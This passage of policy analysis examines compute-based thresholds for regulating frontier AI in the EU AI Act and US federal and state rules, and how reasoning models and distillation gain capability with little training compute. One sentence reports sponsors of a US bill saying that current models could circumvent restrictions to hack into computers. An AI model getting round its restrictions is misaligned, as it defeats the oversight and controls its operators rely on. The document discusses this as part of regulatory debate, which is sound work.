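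The more important exclusions let providers leave out failed experiments, safety tests and synthetic data that anyone can download. In distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one, providers also need not count the training of the large model. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, then 2 × 10^24 to train a small one on the large model's answers. The small model's total is 2 × 10^24 plus the operations used to generate those answers, which could leave it well below the threshold even if it has much of the large model's ability. It would then join the class only if it were designated.

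The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so the true figure could be just over the threshold when an honest estimate is 7.7 × 10^24. That error is small compared with the yearly growth of the largest training runs.

### What the number was meant to catch

Only models at the top of the market reached the threshold in 2023. The first, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March of that year and trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Epoch's list includes only three others from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Inflection-2, from the start-up Inflection AI.

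The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act "initially" used a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations to capture the most advanced models. It notes that training one cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies made them, though this might change. The group was small largely because training was so expensive. But a fixed amount of compute gets cheaper every year as chips improve, and companies had begun to spend far more on training.

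### Forecasts of the caseload

In spring 2025 two teams forecast how quickly the number of models above the threshold would grow. Kumar and Manning projected total training compute up to 2028 and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. They expected more models to cross the fixed threshold each year than the year before.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) applied a similar method only to models that Epoch AI considers notable, for example because they are highly cited or state of the art. The researchers first projected the largest training run in each year from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. They then assumed that the year's other models would be distributed below it as they were between 2010 and 2024, adjusting for how many developers were likely to be near the top. In the median scenario,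 the compute used in the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and the number of notable models grows 18% a year. In the conservative scenario, investment stalls once companies have finished the data centres then under construction. In the aggressive one, investors put about $1 trillion into a single cluster by 2030.

In the table, the low and high figures are the ends of a 90% interval for Kumar and Manning's forecast, and the conservative and aggressive scenarios for Epoch AI's.

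| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | Fixed, 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 | – | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | Fixed, 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Kumar and Manning | Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Each year to 2028 | – | 14 to 16 | – |
| Epoch AI | Fixed, 10^26 | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | Fixed, 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
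| Epoch AI | Within a factor of ten of the largest run | During 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |

Even in Epoch AI's aggressive scenario, a moving threshold keeps the regulator's caseload to a few dozen new models a year. But the caseload is less predictable than Kumar and Manning's steady 14 to 16 suggests, because the number of models near the frontier depends on how many companies can keep up with the leader. In Epoch AI's scenarios, the number of such models ranges from 3 to 56, which is proportionally a wider spread than for the fixed threshold in the same year.

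### The count so far

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It suspected that another 22 were below the threshold but could not be sure. Twelve developers, including Aramco, Huawei and Mistral, had made the 33 models, so the "handful of companies" had grown too.

The total is uncertain. Epoch AI rates its compute estimates as high-precision for only 9 of the 33 models, low-precision for 14 and speculative for 10. For eight models it gives no figure, and infers from their performance and their developers' resources that they must have crossed the threshold. When Epoch tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Twelve of the listed models are within that factor of the threshold. A regulator with access to companies' records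 can make better estimates, but outsiders who want to check the regulator's list have to rely on estimates like these.

Epoch AI's list ends in mid-2025, too early to test the forecasts for 2027 and beyond, but it allows a rough projection. Companies announced about two models above the threshold each month during 2024. At that rate, there would have been about 67 by the end of November 2026 and would be about 117 by the end of 2028, near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range. The forecast could therefore come true without any acceleration, and there are signs of acceleration. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

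### Two years of attempts to update it

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, coordinated outside experts' work on how to classify models. The Commission (2025) released six of their studies in October 2025 as *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. In the study on compute, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews of the threshold, with regulators and expert groups assessing it in between. They also proposed that companies notify the Commission when they commit resources to pretraining. The Commission's guidelines provide for similar early notification but set no timetable for reviewing the threshold.

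Another of the six studies suggested treating a model's reach, roughly how widely people use it, as a separate sign of systemic risk. The rules would then also cover popular models that aren't especially capable. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* points out that this could increase the number of regulated providers and that officials would need new expertise in harms such as bias and misinformation.

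In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Procedures for enforcement and fines came first on the list, and work on the criteria for systemic risk had moved to a second, lower-priority list. The Commission was thus readier to revisit the value of its threshold than to develop other ways of recognising a risky model. American officials had also turned to the threshold's value first when dealing with computer exports.

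Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. The official text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

In the meantime, legislators had amended the Act because a different forecast had proved wrong. They had expected European standards bodies to finish technical standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, before the rules for those systems were due to take effect in August 2026. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In May 2026, Parliament and the member governments adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

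The EU completed a full legislative procedure in time to correct those dates, but it did not change the compute threshold, which required only a delegated act. The most likely explanation is that the dates created more pressure to act. Companies across the economy faced a deadline they could not meet without the missing standards. An outdated compute threshold inconveniences about a dozen developers, most of which had already begun to comply and would stay above any plausible new threshold.

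### The first months of enforcement

In the year before August 2026, providers had duties but the European Commission could not fine them. During that time, officials received information from developers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues about how they handled systemic risks. Most of the relevant providers signed the voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out a way to meet the Act's requirements.

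The Commission has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Outside help is also limited because few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

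The EU does not yet have its full caseload, because providers of models already on its market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. That later deadline covers practically every released model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, provided it was on sale in Europe.

### Asking developers for the forecast

The Code of Practice deals with the pace of progress differently from the Act. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter must divide each systemic risk into tiers, defined at least partly by what a model can do, and describe the safeguards each tier will require. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The developer must state its assumptions and uncertainties, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies.

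This discloses the forecast, at least to the regulator, and assigns it to the people who know most about the next model. A developer can correct a wrong estimate when it next revises its safety framework, and no legal duty starts or ends on the predicted date, because the safeguards are tied to the capability itself. A predicted date that is too late does harm only if the safeguards take longer to build than the time that remains. Developers have some reason to err in that direction, because a distant date makes it easier to put off expensive preparations. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can compare different companies' dates and check old estimates against the models that followed.

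### Raising the number or keeping it

Those who want a higher threshold can appeal to the Act's own definition. A new model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, about as many as GPT-4, is unlikely to be among the most advanced in late 2026. Its provider must still notify the Commission, take on the full set of duties and then argue to be released from them. The Commission has to examine each argument, and before rejecting one it must show the provider a draft decision and give it a hearing. A unit of 36 people could handle a few of these cases a year, but probably not dozens, and the work would leave it less time for the frontier models.

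But a large increase in the threshold would exempt many capable models. xAI's Grok-3, the biggest run on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. If the Commission had set the threshold at a tenth of that, 4.6 × 10^25, only 6 of the 25 models with a compute estimate would have reached it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an estimated 3.4 × 10^25, would have fallen below the threshold, although it was one of the best models for programming when Anthropic released it in February 2025, the same month as Grok-3.

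Even a threshold of 10^25 is too high to cover some models, and raising it would make this problem worse. DeepSeek's V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the Commission's formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. By February 2025, commentators were warning that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the threshold, as LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) summarises.

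The Act's procedures also add to the usual imbalance in complaints. A provider whose model is wrongly in the class must supply the evidence, but when the threshold misses a model, the Commission or its scientific panel must notice it, gather the evidence and justify a designation, all with the same small staff. This is a good reason to set the threshold too low rather than too high.

The caseload is also lighter than the model counts imply. Providers can apply one copyright policy and many of the same safeguards to all their models, so much of the supervision concerns companies, and only 12 companies were behind the 33 models of mid-2025. The burden would be heaviest for a newcomer with a single model just above the threshold, because it would have no existing policy or safeguards to reuse.

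The think tank ICFG has proposed keeping the present threshold and adding a higher one, with stricter duties for the next generation of models. This would focus the Commission's attention on the frontier while still covering the other models above 10^25, but it would not help newcomers. To help them, the Commission could keep 10^25 as the trigger for notification and use its power under Article 51 to add a capability benchmark. A provider whose model scored well below the current leaders could then cite the result as standard evidence that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, and the Commission could decide most of these cases quickly.

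## The 10^26 line in US federal and state rules

American rule-makers set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The figure first appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. By Epoch AI's estimates, the largest model released by then was GPT-4, which had used about a fifth as much compute. The order set the figure as a temporary one, but three years later it is in the laws of California and New York and in the main frontier-safety bill before Congress.

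### A temporary figure

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful general models. The companies had to report their training plans, who held each model's weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model behave dangerously.

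The Secretary of Commerce was to define which models these duties covered and update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters. At that speed, a cluster performs 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

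The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. The Secretary could have changed the number without asking Congress, but the department kept it in the permanent reporting rule it proposed in September 2024. The department had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### California's vetoed bill

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024, using the order's 10^26 threshold. The early text also covered a model below the threshold if its developer expected it to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a commentary on that version, explains that this provision was meant to account for improvements in algorithms.

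The clause would, in effect, have lowered the threshold automatically as training became more efficient. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model in 2027 needs only about 3.7 × 10^24 operations to match what 10^26 achieved in 2024, and the clause would have covered it. But a developer would have had to predict the model's performance before training it, then compare the prediction with models from 2024 on tests that might have become too easy to show a difference.

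Lawmakers dropped the clause and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which moves the threshold the other way, upward as computation gets cheaper. Suppose a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and runs them at 40% of their peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations then costs about $140 million. If the price of computation falls by a third each year, the same run costs about $41 million after three years, and only runs above roughly 2.4 × 10^26 operations reach the $100 million minimum. By 2027 the final bill's threshold would have been about 65 times higher than the early version's.

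The bill would have required a developer to be able to shut the model down completely, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and hire outside auditors. Amendments described in a California State Assembly committee analysis would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027, in case the threshold proved wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recommends this kind of approach, in which a statute supplies a clear starting definition and an agency can replace it with a better-informed one.

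Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, with the same compute threshold and much lighter duties. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the compute total includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that crosses 10^26 must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model and must report serious safety incidents. If it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, but according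 to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the law sets no standard for what the framework must contain.

Lawmakers made SB 53's definitions harder to change than those in the vetoed bill. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but lawmakers removed that power. They also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must instead assess each year whether the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer still fit the technology. Its recommendations must draw on technical developments, international standards and the views of outside groups, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

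The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, a year after the law took effect. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to pass a bill to make any change. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, it will have grown 25-fold between the day the law took effect and the earliest date an ordinary bill could amend the law.

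New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its financial test covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's. The amended act keeps the 10^26 threshold and uses California's revenue test of $500 million. Developers above both thresholds must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them from January 2027. An agency with general rulemaking power normally cannot change a number in a statute, so correcting the 10^26 threshold would probably also require another act.

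### How many models have passed it

When Trump revoked the executive order, no released model was known to exceed 10^26 operations. xAI released Grok-3, which did, four weeks later, and Kumar and Manning counted two such models by April 2025. The federal reporting duty ended just as the models it was written for began to appear, although the order would have required their developers to report the training runs in advance.

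No reliable count exists of models trained with more than 10^26 operations as of late 2026. Few developers publish their training compute, and California's law doesn't require them to. Since several large companies have kept releasing new generations of models, the number is probably within Epoch AI's forecast of 10 to 80 for the start of 2027.

### Agreement or lock-in

The 10^26 threshold has become harder to change as later rules have adopted it. The table includes the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress.

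| Rule | Training compute above | Further test | Who can change the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Commerce Secretary, at any time |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million, for heavier duties | Legislature, with yearly advice |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Probably only the legislature |
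| FRONTIER Act (pending) | 10^26 | Revenue and spending, for heavier duties | A Commerce official, but only upwards |

The Biden administration also used 10^26 for model weights in its short-lived AI Diffusion Rule. A Senate bill in the last U.S. Congress repeated the order's figure of 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly repeats SB 53's finding that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

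When states copy the threshold, a developer can do one calculation and know where it stands in several of them, and a legislature without technical staff can adopt a definition that companies already understand. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Lawmakers also improved on the federal order, which referred only to the compute used to train a model, by expressly counting the later stages in SB 53.

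But none of the later rules in the table has an equivalent to the order's 10^23 threshold for biological models, which would have covered small, specialised systems. That threshold was the part of the order that best addressed Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

So far, the shared threshold looks more like useful agreement than lock-in. The largest known training run is only about five times the threshold, so it still picks out models near the frontier. It is less suited to monitoring known dangers. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, one of the best models of August 2025, is almost exactly on the line. If efficiency keeps improving, more such models will fall below it, and the agreement will have become lock-in, because several legislatures would have to act to cover those models again.

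### Adding a test of money

Financial tests reduce the burden on small companies, and they account for a company's growth even when its newest model uses less training compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) would go further and base coverage on the developer, for example on its total yearly spending on AI research or computation. Such a rule could still cover a company that shifted its effort from training to inference.

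How legislators combine the tests matters as much as the amounts. SB 1047 would have covered a start-up that spent $2 billion in a year, trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sold nothing, because of what the training cost. Under SB 53, the same start-up has only the lighter duties because it has no revenue. Legislators who use a revenue test assume that dangerous models will come from companies with large sales, and this assumption fails if a developer keeps its best model for its own use.

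### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill sets three levels of duty for developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. All of them must publish reports on new models. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years must also write a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed independent organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

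A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would review the thresholds at least every two years. The official would have to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the thresholds, but could only raise them. The bill in effect assumes that dangerous models will always need at least 10^26 operations.

If the bill's assumption proves wrong because many models above 10^26 are safe, the official can raise the number and the rule remains workable. If a model below the threshold becomes dangerous, the official can't respond. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if it was above the compute threshold. The bill also prevents states from imposing their own new duties on developers for the same catastrophic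 risks, so closing the gap would fall mainly to Congress.

Supporters point to flexibility elsewhere in the bill. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises it for licensing outside evaluators instead of writing technical standards into law. The official must revoke an evaluator's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. This would keep the tests current for models the law covers, but would not affect models below the line.

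### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it in October 2026. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the bill as a translation of ideas from the company's policy framework (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

That framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, uses 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the FRONTIER Act. To be covered, a developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover the start-up with no sales. Anthropic assumes that dangerous models will require more than 10^25 operations and a large company to develop them, but acknowledges that the compute requirement may fall. It recommends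 that a government agency review the framework's threshold yearly and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense.

The leaked draft has a further trigger for blocking a model. The government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Cimino said Anthropic had taken its risk threshold directly from California law. California uses those amounts to define the risks that a developer must write about, but Anthropic's draft would use them to decide when the government can block a model.

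This trigger depends on evidence of danger arriving early enough for a judge to act on it, not on a forecast of training compute. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case in federal court, and that the court would not defer to the department or to independent evaluators. If a model improved faster than officials could assemble a case, the company could keep using it in the meantime. Hashim also criticises the draft for never letting the department set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so any stronger rules would have to come from Congress. Cimino defended the need for a meaningful standard of proof but said the company would reconsider the risk threshold.

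### Triggers based on what a model can do

The Trump administration's June 2026 order uses classified tests of hacking ability, rather than the 10^26 threshold, to identify covered models, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers can then choose to give the government early access. This approach depends on the tests keeping pace with the models. If they don't, the government will miss some models or examine others unnecessarily, but no company has to stop work.

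The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban AI systems that meet its capability triggers. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, defined as traits that could lead to superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Companies that break the ban would face dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

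The bill is based on a forecast that these traits are early steps towards superintelligence, and that banning them leaves time to prevent it. But its sponsors said in September that current models could automate research to build smarter AI and circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are on the list. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, concludes that the bill would outlaw existing models from the leading companies.

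A supporter could reply that this is a reason to act quickly, but a trigger that current models have already passed gives no time to prepare. Officials would face strong pressure to let the rule collapse, either by reading "automate" narrowly or by not enforcing the ban. If they did enforce it, and the listed traits turned out not to lead to superintelligence, developers would still face prison for building systems with those traits until Congress changed the law.

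## Reasoning models: capability gains that training compute did not show

Rule-makers in Brussels and Washington chose thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 training operations in late 2023, when developers improved their models mainly by pretraining larger ones on more text. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. It was far better at mathematics and science than OpenAI's earlier models, but a count of training operations would have shown little of the improvement.

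### GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In a 2025 article written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI compared o1 at its highest effort setting with GPT-4o, the non-reasoning model that OpenAI probably built it from. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Epoch AI's best guess was that the added training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. The same compute spent on further pretraining would have barely changed the scores. A developer that had pretrained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations could have added the same proportion of extra training and stayed below the EU's threshold.

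The comparison does not separate the effects of o1's extra training from those of the additional compute it used on each answer. Epoch AI also relied on estimates and was not certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o.

DeepSeek gave firmer figures for its own reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that 512 Nvidia H800 chips ran for about 198 hours to train a trial version, R1-Zero, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Preparing data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total was about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the $2 per chip-hour that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) assumes. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% during training.

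The $294,000 excludes the training of V3, the model DeepSeek started from, which took 2.788 million chip-hours and cost about $5.6 million. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts R1's added training at about 5% of the total. Epoch AI's article gives a much higher figure for R1-Zero, a fifth of V3's pretraining compute, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's chip-hours.

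### How a small amount of training adds so much

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the steps in its successful attempts more likely. In DeepSeek's method, an attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward for all attempts at that problem. If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the model succeeds in 4 of 16 attempts, the average is 0.25. Each success then scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25.

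If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore has to start from a strong pretrained model that can already solve some of the problems. Pretraining is expensive and supplies most of the knowledge, and reinforcement learning makes the model use that knowledge more reliably.

Developers and users can also raise performance after training by spending more compute on each question. The simplest way is to let the model try repeatedly. If it solves a problem in 20% of attempts and a program can check whether an answer is correct, ten attempts have a 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, chance of producing at least one success. This takes ten times the inference compute of a single attempt and no additional training. A longer chain of reasoning, or tools such as web search or a programming environment, can have a similar effect within one attempt.

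A developer pays for training once, but every use of the model adds an inference cost. This could limit who benefits from a capability that depends on long reasoning and give regulators some time before it spreads. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly, so the delay may be short. Hardware is improving too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while the raw computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold.

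Distilling a large model into a small one lets a developer reuse the compute that went into the large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. DeepSeek did the same with reasoning by training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba on R1's answers. *DeepSearch* (2025) compiles results from six tests, on which Alibaba's original model averaged 29.1, Alibaba's own improved version 36.4, and DeepSeek's version 49.5.

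When providers count a distilled model's training compute, the EU lets them leave out the compute used to train the larger model it was distilled from. A rule requiring them to include it would be hard to apply when the larger model belongs to a competitor. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. MiniMax could not have reported Claude's training compute, because Anthropic does not publish it.

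### The GPT-5 that forecasters expected

Each main generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used only about a tenth of that, and less than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier.

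Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to the difference in returns between pretraining and later training. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for the later stages. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning methods let developers get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could match the result by cutting pretraining to $20 million and still spending $2 million on later training.

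OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, more problems to train on and more time, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* goes further, saying that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base, so 18 months of improvement came from later training alone.

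Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary. Developers could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning tenfold every few months only because they had started with so little. Once reinforcement learning made up a large part of the budget, tripling it would cost almost as much as tripling the whole budget. OpenAI would then have to use larger training runs again, and GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

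### Where the compute went by 2026

Developers have moved a growing share of their spending to training after pretraining, although the published figures vary widely and use different units. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a budget for this later training of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and says that 85% of the compute in Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that the model equalled those two leading models on programming tests.

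The phone maker Xiaomi provides the most detailed recent account. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the company spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its largest model. The paper does not give the cost of pretraining, but Denain and Wu's method gives a rough estimate. The model uses 42 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives 7.6 × 10^24 operations. Pretraining would cost about $17 million on H800 chips running at a quarter of their peak speed and rented for $2 an hour.

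| Model | Date | Later training | Compared with | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% | All training | Chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 5% | All training, including V3 | Chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% | Pretraining | Cost |
| Composer 2.5 | 2026 | 85% | All training, including the open base | Compute |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | October 2026 | About 15% (reinforcement learning only) | Pretraining | Estimated cost |

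Reinforcement learning could account for anywhere from 6% to 29% of the cost of training Xiaomi's model, given the range of chip speeds and prices that Denain and Wu consider. Its share of the operations, which the threshold is based on, must be much smaller. It ran for about 30 steps of at most 3.7 billion tokens each, or 111 billion in total, against 30 trillion in pretraining. Generating and grading the attempts took further operations, but the whole stage probably added no more than a few per cent to the total. Its share of the cost is higher because chips work far below their peak speed during reinforcement learning.

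During this stage the model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Under a law that counts compute from every stage of training, as the EU's guidelines and California's SB 53 do, the model's total compute would have risen only slightly.

Such a law would work better for Composer 2.5. Suppose the open model had taken 5 × 10^24 operations to train, half the EU's threshold. If that was 15% of the final total, Composer 2.5 took about 3.3 × 10^25, and anyone who counted only pretraining would have missed more than four-fifths of it.

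Nobody yet knows how best to divide a large model's training compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, for a fixed amount of compute, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Xiaomi's model is 1,500 times larger than the 680-million-parameter model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that reinforcement learning yields so little per operation that developers can't scale it far. Epoch AI replies that the evidence is limited and that the methods have probably become much more efficient since o1.

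Counting only the compute used in the final training run also leaves out most of the compute a developer uses for research. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and for 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax over slightly later periods. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. Competitors who learn which experiments worked can avoid much of that spending.

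### Models that stayed below the lines

Several strong models have used less pretraining compute than the EU's 10^25 threshold. The next table applies the Commission's formula to the published sizes of five of them.

| Model | Pretraining (FLOP) | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 71% on AIME 2024 for the trial version |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | At least 3.5 × 10^24 | Comparable to GPT-5 on reasoning tests |
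| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | Comparable to GPT-5.2 on reasoning tests |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3 to 6 months behind the frontier in reasoning |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.6 × 10^24 | 71.9 on DeepSWE, against 73.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.0 for Claude Opus 5 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 matched GPT-5 on reasoning with less than a twentieth of the training compute that Epoch AI attributes to GPT-5. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) shows how more inference can make up for a smaller training run. The Flash version used about a quarter of the Pro version's pretraining compute but performed comparably on reasoning when allowed a longer reasoning process.

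DeepSeek-V4-Pro may be over the threshold. Its pretraining compute came within 3% of the threshold, and DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each field and distilled them all into one model. If the operations from those stages that count toward the threshold exceed 3% of the pretraining total, the model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission tolerates an error of 30%, so two acceptable estimates could fall on different sides of the threshold.

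The models trained with less compute still have weaknesses. DeepSeek attributes V3.2's narrower world knowledge to its lower training compute, and V4-Flash trails the Pro version on the hardest agent tasks. Xiaomi's model nearly equals the leaders at programming, but it scored 47.9 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit security flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5. A regulator worried about hacking would learn more from that gap than from the programming scores.

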